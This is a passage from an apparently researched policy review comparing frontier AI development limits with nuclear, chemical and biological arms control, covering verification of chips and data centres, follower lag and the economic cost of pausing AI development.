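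Imitating a leading model takes much less computation than developing it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the ECI in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had reached less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about one eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ used for GPT-5. xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Kimi K2.5 to have used more computation than either model.

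Followers can save money by using better methods, many of which researchers publish. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer's count of its own operations would leave out the help it got from the stronger model. In April 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* carried a piece on whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier in these ways. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think determined actors could probably steal the algorithms, and a thief who got the weights would avoid the cost of training.

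How long a pause among the leaders would last depends partly on how much of the followers' progress is copying. A company that depends on distillation can approach the frontier but will find it hard to pass it, so if the leaders stopped, it would soon have nothing stronger to learn from. The pause would then last longer than the present lag suggests. If followers would have made most of the same progress alone, the lag is a fair guide to how long a pause would last. The available comparisons measure the lag but don't show which is the case.

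### Two superpowers and a few chemical companies

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that the United States and China lack the "absolute monopoly" over AI that the Cold War superpowers had over the bomb. But the two countries have most of the world's computing power, they argue, and could therefore settle which controls apply to advanced systems. In fact the superpowers' monopoly was never absolute. Britain, France and China all had the bomb by 1964, and the American–Soviet missile treaties of the 1970s left them out. The treaties could work without them because their arsenals were far smaller, and any of the three would have needed many years to catch up.

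By that test, a deal between the United States and China looks reasonably sound, since all seven developers in the table come from those two countries. A deal among American companies alone looks much worse, because their nearest outside rivals are only months behind.

A missile treaty, however, bound two governments that owned the missiles, whereas private companies build nearly all the leading AI models. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because companies have to obey the law in a way that states do not, and even a country with no leading developer can fine a multinational. They add that governments may try to catch up once they notice the gap, which would make states developers again.

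Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol defined a sufficient group. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, by parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the listed chemicals. A few industrial countries could meet that share because a handful of large companies, with DuPont the biggest, made much of the supply. The United States alone would pass a two-thirds threshold for AI if the threshold were based on compute.

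Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a treaty that covers two-thirds of emissions prevents roughly two-thirds of the harm, and secret production in eastern China slowed the recovery without undoing it. But if the worry about AI is that somebody will build or release one particularly dangerous model, a group with 90% of the compute may still fail because of a developer in the other 10%. Its success then depends on whether anyone outside the group can build such a model, and how soon.

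### Why Dasdan sees low barriers

Dasdan rates the barriers to entering AI as low and the barriers to nuclear weapons as very high. Dasdan reasons that a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars while a nuclear programme costs billions, and that better algorithms keep lowering the price of AI models. The main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that matched leading reasoning models in early 2025 with much less compute. Klyman and Piliero similarly describe AI development as spread over "tens of firms and countries", although they acknowledge that few actors have the compute to build advanced models.

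Part of the disagreement is about what the price includes. Dasdan's figure is for developing one model, while the billions in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* are for a supercomputer, which a company can use for many training runs or rent out between them. Renting costs less than building, but it requires the agreement of an owner with enough chips in one place.

The rest comes from counting different groups. The cost of matching any given model falls every year, so more organisations can do it, and Dasdan's list of companies, universities, nations and open-source communities describes them fairly. At least four and perhaps ten companies can attempt to train the next leading model, which costs more every year. DeepSeek showed that a company with limited hardware could join this second group, but it was a specialised developer with its own large computing resources, which most universities and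 open-source communities lack.

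## Verifying AI development compared with nuclear, chemical and biological arms control

If the American and Chinese governments agreed to limit frontier AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying. To verify limits on any technology, inspectors need something to count, physical traces to detect, the right to inspect, and a way to find whatever a state has not declared. Nuclear weapons meet these needs best and biological weapons worst. AI falls between them, with large training runs closer to nuclear weapons and small-scale work closer to biological ones.

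### Nuclear weapons

The IAEA counts uranium and plutonium in states that have renounced nuclear weapons. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), each state reports where it keeps its nuclear material and how much it has at each site. Inspectors visit to check the accounts monthly, quarterly or yearly, depending on how quickly the state could turn the material into a weapon. The agency had about $150 million for verification in 2022.

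Nuclear inspectors can measure material against the amount needed for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates this amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and tries to catch any diversion of that much. Critics say a bomb might need only an eighth as much. The material is also easy to identify because it is radioactive. Inspectors use detectors, weigh containers and take samples for analysis.

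Inspectors do not have to measure everything precisely. Suppose a state has taken a little material from one container in ten. Each container tested has a 90% chance of being intact, so the chance that all n look intact is 0.9ⁿ. With 22 containers this falls just below 10%, so the inspectors have a 90% chance of catching the theft. The answer is almost the same whether the store holds one thousand containers or ten thousand. The agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection with the most sensitive material.

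These accounts cover only the sites a state has declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s using secret ones. In response, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit suspect locations elsewhere in a country. More than half of the NPT's members without nuclear weapons have accepted it. For the many that have not, the agency does not certify that there are no hidden facilities.

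Even with this power, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker finds that they rely mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which use spies, satellite images and trade records. The American–Soviet missile treaties from 1987 on divided the work in a similar way. Inspectors counted and measured missiles at declared sites, and each government used its own satellites to search for missiles elsewhere.

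According to Baker, the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement (non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans) has had no known major failure. That record is impressive, but it would not include a secret programme that nobody has found. These systems also do not help when a government shuts inspectors out, as Iran has done.

### Chemical weapons

The chemical inspectorate checks stocks of weapons, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle chemicals with military uses. The treaty sorts these chemicals into lists, called schedules, by the risk they pose. Member states declare what they hold, and inspectors visit to check the declarations.

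*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) takes two inspection powers in the Chemical Weapons Convention as models for AI. Inspectors may interview staff at a site, and any member state may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, perhaps because the threat alone deters cheating, or because governments are reluctant to set a precedent that rivals could use against them.

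Chemical weapons are easiest to detect after someone uses them, because laboratories can identify nerve agents and their breakdown products in soil and blood. Before use, a plant that could make them may look much like one that makes pesticides, so inspectors depend heavily on honest declarations, which Syria did not provide.

The schedules can also fall out of date. In September 2017 the inspectorate confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Five months later, someone poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Russia had never declared any Novichok agents, and the schedules did not list them until members amended the treaty in 2019.

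### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for counting anything. Counts would mean little anyway, because a small sample of microbes can grow into a large one within days, and the same kind of fermenter can serve a brewery, a vaccine maker or a weapons programme.

The most telling physical evidence of the Soviet programme came from an accident. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and no inspector had the right to investigate on site. Treaty members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

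Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing defence and commercial secrets, and the talks collapsed. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, attributes the failure to ordinary political disputes, including one over export controls, but thinks the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

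### What inspectors of AI would have to check

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on counting chips or the operations they perform. Data and algorithms are just as necessary to build a model, but satellites can't photograph them as they can data centres.

The count has no natural unit, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which prohibit training runs above a limit that ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a factor of a thousand. The IAEA and its critics differ by a factor of about eight at most over how much material a bomb needs. One reason is that the size of a training run is only a rough guide to what the model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, in which trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards.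 No comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, adapts an IAEA framework to AI. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared models came from the declared training and passed any required tests. They would also have to account for all the work done in known data centres and establish that there are no hidden ones. A cheating state would exploit the weakest check, so the whole system would be only as strong as that check. The framework covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months, which leaves out most small uses of a finished model.

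The simplest way to locate AI chips is to inspect them in person. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established and strong but invasive, and video inspection as weaker. It also proposes asking a buyer, at short notice, to send back randomly chosen chips, which would be hard for a buyer who had resold them. It rates this method as strong but novel.

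A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the software version feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method can show that a chip has not gone to a distant country, but not which building it is in.

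**Confirming what the chips are doing.** A known data centre can run permitted and forbidden work on the same machines. Baker and colleagues propose six ways to tell them apart, which they call layers because each could in principle verify compliance alone:

- security features inside the chips that record what they run;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors outside the chips that measure power use and similar signals;
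- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- intelligence gathering by governments.

Inspectors compare the sensor readings with the computing jobs that a data centre's owner declares, and rerun parts of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the declared jobs add up to the total implied by the power readings, no jobs are missing. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, performs about 10²⁵ operations a month at 40% of full speed. But an error of 10% in the inspectors' estimate of that total would amount to 10²⁴ operations a month, as much as the strictest of the proposals would permit for an entire training run.

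Random sampling could help here too. If someone had tampered with 1% of the chips, testing 230 chosen at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip, even in a very large data centre. This assumes that the test can reliably tell altered chips from sound ones. Ansari reports that nobody has yet built the leading designs for chips with built-in controls, let alone tested them against physical attack.

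Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail at showing that no undeclared facility exists. They report that Epoch AI had located the facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for.

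Satellite images can reveal a data centre with the capacity of about 10,000 H100 chips, which draws roughly 10 megawatts and has distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller data centres look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. This threshold comes from a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if they were deliberately concealed.

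A site with 10,000 chips running at 40% of full speed would complete a frontier-scale training run of 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. A government could therefore pass every inspection of its declared data centres and still train a powerful model elsewhere. Iraq exploited roughly the same gap in nuclear inspections. Tracking every new chip from the factory would limit the search for hidden chips to those already sold, but this depends on the chip supply chain remaining concentrated.

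Research is harder still to monitor. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligent AI, examined how governments could verify compliance with a ban on research that makes AI more capable. He cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the new algorithms used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But researchers often need far more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale, and inspectors would have a better chance of detecting those larger experiments.

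### How ready the methods are

In 2023, Baker compared verifying AI development with verifying nuclear arms control, considering only the training of models on very large numbers of specialised chips. Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors had overcome. The preparation would include affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited inspection system that governments could later expand, just as the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

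Critics doubt that the nuclear record applies to AI, usually because AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, and companies do much of the research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where a nuclear method would fail, because the failure shows what AI would need instead. The objections also apply more to some parts of Baker's argument than to others. Inspectors can count chips, but the comparison offers little help with a stolen copy of a model or an idea for a better algorithm.

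Two years later, Baker and colleagues judged that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation. They could outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but warned that states could probably get around the chip features and external devices until researchers had made substantial progress. Many of these technologies do not exist yet.

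Scher's ranking is similar. Of 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, he considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising for finding secret projects. Governments could introduce both without much difficulty, but checking what chips are doing would need significant research first.

The verification methods that are ready now depend on people, which may become a weakness. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing works less well when a secret project has few staff or loyal ones. By the estimates Scher uses, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so a secret project would have to recruit from a small group that governments could watch. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will need far fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher therefore expects hidden data centres to matter more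 as that happens.

Ansari rated 20 verification mechanisms, mostly involving hardware, on a scale from deployable now to speculative. Physical inspection, power monitoring and cloud companies' own records are deployable now. Counting operations inside a chip and proving mathematically how a developer trained a model still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, a total of five and a half to eight years.

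Ansari concludes from this that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. Ansari's own ratings only partly support this, because physical inspection and controls on chipmaking equipment are among the core treaty mechanisms and both are at least partly available now. The ratings are also one author's reading of published work. Even the mature methods need tougher testing. For instance, software that classifies data-centre activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against users trying to deceive it.

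Koopmanschap and Barten sound more optimistic about declared sites, where they think existing ideas are technically sufficient to prevent violations. If monitoring left any doubt, they reason, the authorities could cut the power. Similarly, governments could halt the production of new chips if they could not track them. Ansari asks the harder question of how to enforce a limit while permitted work continues. It is easier to check that a data centre is idle than that it is running only permitted work. A complete shutdown would be easy to verify but would cost governments and companies far more.

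*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible AI agreements and how states might verify them. It adopts deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics so that its conclusions do not depend on everything going well. A later article, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

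Inspectors of AI development may also have little time. The IAEA schedules its inspections to discover missing material before a state can finish a bomb. A large training run may last only a few months, and once it ends, its owner can copy the weights. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run only after that point provides information but no warning. Inspectors would need to monitor AI developers during the run, which would give them more chance to learn things beyond whether the run is forbidden.

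### The price of being inspected

Inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this helps explain why arms control is so rare. A state will accept limits only if it can see enough to be sure that its rival is complying, but the same access may show it where the rival's forces are weak and what to attack in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would satisfy the inspecting state without exposing the inspected state to too much risk.

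Sometimes no such level exists. Daley describes the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

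Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, relate the problem to how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry and other activities. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, so states can do much of the checking by satellite. To find out what a biotechnology plant makes, inspectors may have to go inside, where they will see valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. When a technology is widely integrated and its military uses are hard to distinguish, verification therefore needs the most intrusive inspections where owners have the most secrets to protect.

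Daley places large AI data centres between these cases. The centres are easy to see once located, but one cluster may handle commercial, scientific, intelligence and military work. Records that show whether a training run stayed below a limit might also reveal how fast a country can assemble computing power or how a leading company organises its work.

Baker's nuclear evidence suggests that states can tolerate a good deal of exposure. Nearly all of them agreed to disclose their civilian nuclear sites, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The parallel is strongest for the location of data centres, many of which are already public knowledge. It is weaker for their contents, because a copied set of weights would give a rival the model itself, while a missile's location reveals only where the missile is.

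Verification researchers hope to separate evidence of compliance from other information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack's team works, says an ideal scheme would show a state that its rival is obeying the rules while protecting both states' most important secrets. For example, a chip could confirm that a run stayed below a limit without disclosing the code or data. Daley calls this quality filterability and adds that the inspected state should be able to check what information left the building. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrowly defined tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that they could do so against a determined government.

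Better technology could make agreement harder. A government that hands over harmless-looking records today has to consider what a rival could learn from them with future AI. If it shares less for that reason, the rival will be less sure that it is complying and may ask for more access, which makes the worry worse. Opponents of an agreement can exploit the remaining uncertainty at home, as opponents of a test ban did in the Cold War by stressing the assumptions most favourable to a cheat trying to muffle an explosion.

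Daley's argument assumes that both governments want an agreement. If one expects its lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage, it has little reason to let the other monitor its work.

### How often states have accepted inspections

In April 2026, two teams used Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements to look at the wider record. They worked during a two-day online research sprint that the university organised for about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and students, so both sets of results are preliminary.

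In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide. Nearly 40% provide none. The others let members raise concerns, require them to report on themselves, or give an independent body the right to check compliance. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tefera and colleagues conclude that rivals reach such agreements only when they feel vulnerable to each other but trust each other enough to negotiate.

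The team's examples suggest that it applied "independent" loosely. They include the missile agreements of the 1970s, which Baker describes as having no inspections, and the treaties of 1987 and 1991, under which each side inspected the other. The IAEA and the chemical inspectorate also continued inspections under older agreements during the decade without new ones. The 40% figure is better evidence that states often sign arms control agreements without any means of checking compliance, and it does not show how many of those agreements worked.

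*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of checking mechanisms, how much inspectors may see, and whether inspections happen automatically. The START I missile treaty scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles at 54 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 49. The biological weapons treaty scored 19 despite having no inspectors.

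The team chose the weights, and the scores measure what agreements provide for, not how many violations inspectors caught. High-scoring agreements do not always last, as the United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and New START has expired. Still, the pattern is consistent with the evidence on small groups. Agreements covering more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Miars and colleagues attribute the strongest verification systems to two rivals having equal reason and ability to demand them.

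An agreement between the United States and China would have two main parties, but they would be less evenly matched, since the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. Miars and colleagues think reporting duties, with further checks when a model passes some threshold, are more realistic for AI than deep access to systems and training data. AI would then have weaker checks than the missile treaties had, at least at first.

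The table compares the four technologies.

| Technology | What inspectors count | Physical trace | Who inspects | What they missed or might miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Uranium, plutonium and, in some treaties, missiles | Radiation, particles, large facilities, explosions | The IAEA, or the rival state under missile treaties | Iraq's secret facilities |
| Chemical weapons | Declared weapons, plants and listed chemicals | Residues after use, little that is distinctive at civilian plants | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Syria's continued use, undeclared Novichok agents |
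| Biological weapons | Nothing | Outbreaks, equipment that also has civilian uses | Nobody | Most of the Soviet programme |
| Frontier AI | Chips and operations, with no agreed limit | Buildings, power use and cooling at large sites, very little at small ones | No international body | Hidden data centres, small-scale research, copied models |

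## Substitutes and the benefits given up

A government would not accept a limit that made it give up too much, even if inspections were perfect. How much it gives up depends on whether another technology can do the same job and on how much it loses by waiting. Ratings of AI often merge these two factors. Dasdan, for example, rates AI as having no substitutes, partly on the grounds that anyone who holds back falls irreversibly behind. But falling behind is a loss from waiting, and it happens only if rivals do not wait too. A technology can have no substitute and still be postponed with little loss. A new vaccine for a rare disease may be the only one, yet delaying it a month for a safety check does little harm.

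### What replaced CFCs and chemical weapons

A substitute can be developed after people learn of a danger. According to C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, chemical companies responded to the 1974 warning about the ozone layer by developing ways to make hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that later replaced CFCs. A few large companies held the first patents. Other companies, including some in developing countries, then patented their own processes, and competition from unpatented alternatives limited what the patent holders could charge.

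Each use of CFCs needed its own replacement. For solvents, *Safeguarding the Ozone Layer and the Global Climate System* (2005), a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, describes many workable alternatives but also a few applications that had none. Users could also reduce emissions by containing and recycling the gases they already had. HFCs, which were used as substitutes, turned out to warm the climate. IGSD (2014), an environmental policy institute, warned that their warming effect could grow thirty-fold by 2050 without fast action, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut them back.

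Chemical weapons took longer to replace because their main remaining purpose was to deter other chemical weapons. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use but not their possession, and many countries, including the United States, reserved the right to retaliate in kind, according to U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. In 1985 Congress ordered the Pentagon to destroy its old stockpile, but the Pentagon still planned a new generation of chemical weapons. It dropped that plan in 1991, and President George H. W. Bush promised that the United States would not use chemical weapons even if an enemy used them first.

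The Los Angeles Times' *Cohen, Albright Lobby for Chemical Arms Pact* reported that the Pentagon did not claim to need chemical weapons when the Senate debated the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. General John Shalikashvili, the country's top military officer, told Congress that the 1991 Gulf War had proved that the United States could deter gas attacks without gas of its own. Critics replied that giving up retaliation in kind would leave American troops exposed. Shalikashvili's argument also applied best to the country with the strongest conventional forces in the world. Syria's government, whose forces were much weaker, kept using gas after it joined the treaty.

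### No clear example of a great power giving up an irreplaceable weapon

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear historical case of great powers limiting their work on a powerful weapon that had no ready substitute. This finding does not cover smaller states, which can rely on an ally for protection. It also excludes agreements that limit only where states deploy a weapon, because a government can respond to a forbidden deployment with its own much faster than it can restart years of research.

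The table tests the claim against six agreements.

| Agreement | What the major powers restricted | What they relied on instead | Strength as a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | The number and size of battleships | Cruisers and submarines | Weak |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests | Weak |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Missiles on land and at sea | Weak, since it limits deployment |
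| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing and stockpiling the weapons | Nuclear weapons | Weak |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Most missile defences | The threat of retaliation | The strongest of the six |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Conventional and nuclear arms | Weak |

The history of biological weapons supports the claim, because the one major power that seems to have wanted them did not give them up. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before any treaty required it, and kept his nuclear weapons. A ban also suited the great powers because poorer states might otherwise have used germs as a cheap alternative to the bomb. The Soviet Union evidently still saw some use for biological weapons, because it signed the treaty banning them but expanded its secret programme.

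The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is harder to reconcile with the claim. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as a limit on deployment, but Article V also banned developing and testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Nothing else could shoot down a missile, yet the treaty lasted thirty years. They answer that the defences of the time would not have changed the strategic balance, and that the United States left the treaty once better ones looked possible. This defends the claim on the grounds that the technology was weak, not that it was replaceable. But the two governments could not be sure in 1972 that it would stay weak, so the treaty is at least a partial exception.

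The claim is also difficult to refute. After a government has given up a weapon, a historian can nearly always argue that the weapon was not very powerful or could be replaced. A fair test would use judgements made at the time, such as the British assessment of biological weapons. Few technologies are both powerful and irreplaceable, and nuclear weapons are the clearest case, so the historical record contains little more than one refusal to give such a technology up. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves point out that an "intelligent" technology has no precedent, so AI may lead to new political arrangements.

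The superpowers eventually reduced their nuclear arsenals without a substitute. Once each side could retaliate after a surprise attack, one more warhead added very little. Emery-Xu and colleagues think something similar could happen with AI if developers learned to build safe systems and more powerful ones offered only a modest improvement. The AI a country already had would then be a reasonable substitute for the next model.

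### What could replace more capable models

The most obvious substitute is the AI that already exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², while letting people keep using current models. They concede that this would give up beneficial capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The agreement would also end the American lead in AI.

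A pause could at first improve the service customers get. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that spends half of its compute on making its AI more capable, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. One proposal for a pause, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would give all of the company's compute to customers. In Gan's model, the value of the service grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so the switch would multiply that value by √(100/45), or about 1.5. Customers would be worse off only when, without the pause, better models would have made each unit of compute about 2.2 times as productive for them. Under this stylised formula, extra compute for existing models could make up for the lack of better ones for a time, but only briefly if AI would otherwise have improved quickly.

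Narrow scientific models are a second option. AlphaFold, for example, gives biologists much of what they might want from a more general system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scher and colleagues would allow specialised AI of this kind, along with uses such as self-driving cars. Narrow models would keep the benefits in fields with well-defined problems and good data, but they could not replace a general assistant that both writes software and summarises contracts.

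Narrow models can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company, who used AI to search for toxic molecules. Within hours they had about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software predicted to be far more toxic. An agreement that replaced general models with specialised ones would need separate rules for work like this, much as governments later needed rules for HFCs.

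A country without its own advanced model could instead use someone else's over the internet, while the model stays in the owner's data centre. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast training costs of around $100 million with running costs of perhaps a few cents per use, so sharing access is cheap once the model exists. Shared access could preserve nearly all of the ordinary commercial benefit. However, the country would give up independence, because the owner could cut it off or read its requests, and few armed forces would accept that. Shared access is therefore a better substitute for countries that would otherwise build their own models than for the United States and China, which would be the likely owners. It also cannot replace a model that nobody is allowed to build.

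### How large the benefits are

Economists have measured large gains from AI on particular tasks and much smaller ones in the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Chatbots were widespread by 2024, but users reported saving only about 3% of their working time. Official records showed no significant change in earnings or hours, and the study ruled out effects larger than 1%.

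Speeding up one task adds little to final output if the rest of the job takes as long as before. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American output by only 1% to 2% over ten years, largely because he expected it to be cost-effective for only a small share of tasks. If he is right, a delay would give up little output.

These results come from models older than those of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what much more capable ones could do. New technology can also take decades to raise measured productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. AI might differ from earlier office technology if it speeds up research itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who argued that its effects could then resemble those of the first Industrial Revolution.

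AI companies' revenue is also an unreliable measure of the benefit. It can understate what customers gain, because they pay only when a service is worth at least its price to them. But it can also overstate what the economy gains, because some of the money replaces spending on other software or on staff.

### The cost of a two-year delay

Suppose a new generation of AI would add 1%, or $300 billion a year, to the output of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one. Economists usually discount future benefits, counting a dollar next year as worth a little less than a dollar now. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $300 billion every year, starting a year from now, is worth $300 billion ÷ 0.05, or $6 trillion today.

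A two-year delay moves all the benefits back by two years, so their value today falls to $6 trillion ÷ 1.05², or about $5.44 trillion. The delay costs about $560 billion, only 9.3% of the total, while a permanent ban would cost all $6 trillion.

The percentage does not depend on the size of the benefits, or on whether they arrive at once or gradually, as long as they arrive in the same pattern two years later. For a delay of T years and a discount rate r, the share lost is 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵀ. The next table shows this share for three delays. The longest matters because Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades.

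| Delay | Discount rate 3% | Discount rate 5% | Discount rate 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.7% | 9.3% | 14.3% |
| 5 years | 13.7% | 21.6% | 31.9% |
| 20 years | 44.6% | 62.3% | 78.5% |

Gan gets a similar result from a more detailed model. In one policy, a company first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed while keeping all its spare compute on safety. Customers lose all the value of the service for two years, but only 13% of its value over five. The five-year loss is small because most of the value comes late. Compute quadruples every year in the model, so the square-root rule doubles the value of the service every year, even before counting improvements in the AI. If the first year is worth 1, the next four are worth 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the first two years account for 3 of the total 31.

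Some benefits are lost if they are delayed, because people who die during the delay never receive a treatment that arrives after it. Bostrom (2026) builds on this point in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, though many versions of his model favour a brief pause just before full deployment. The argument relies on superintelligence greatly improving or prolonging people's lives, and it covers only people who already exist. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will think extinction far worse and will accept a longer delay.

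A pause could also shrink a leading country's lead. In a scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause and fewer than six after both sides had obeyed it for two years. This loss may matter more to the leader than the postponed income, because the leader cannot expect to get its lead back when the pause ends.

### Dependence and accidents

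How much people give up when a technology is restricted depends on when the restriction comes. A ban on CFCs became less disruptive with time because companies developed replacements, while restrictions on encryption became more disruptive because banks and online shops came to rely on it. AI looks more like encryption. A company that has reorganised its work around AI may have let go of the staff and dropped the systems it would need to go back, and its customers may have done the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues relate this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which early rules may miss the real risks, but by the time the risks are clear the technology may be in the hands of people who are less willing to accept rules.

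People who depend on AI would lose more if governments withdrew existing models than if they halted new ones, since a halt would leave them with the tools they already use. That difference could disappear. Scher and colleagues argue that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of others. A fixed limit on training would also become less effective over time. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. After five years, a training run of about 4 × 10²¹ operations could match one that took 10²⁴ at the start. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit enough to catch many harmless projects, or restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

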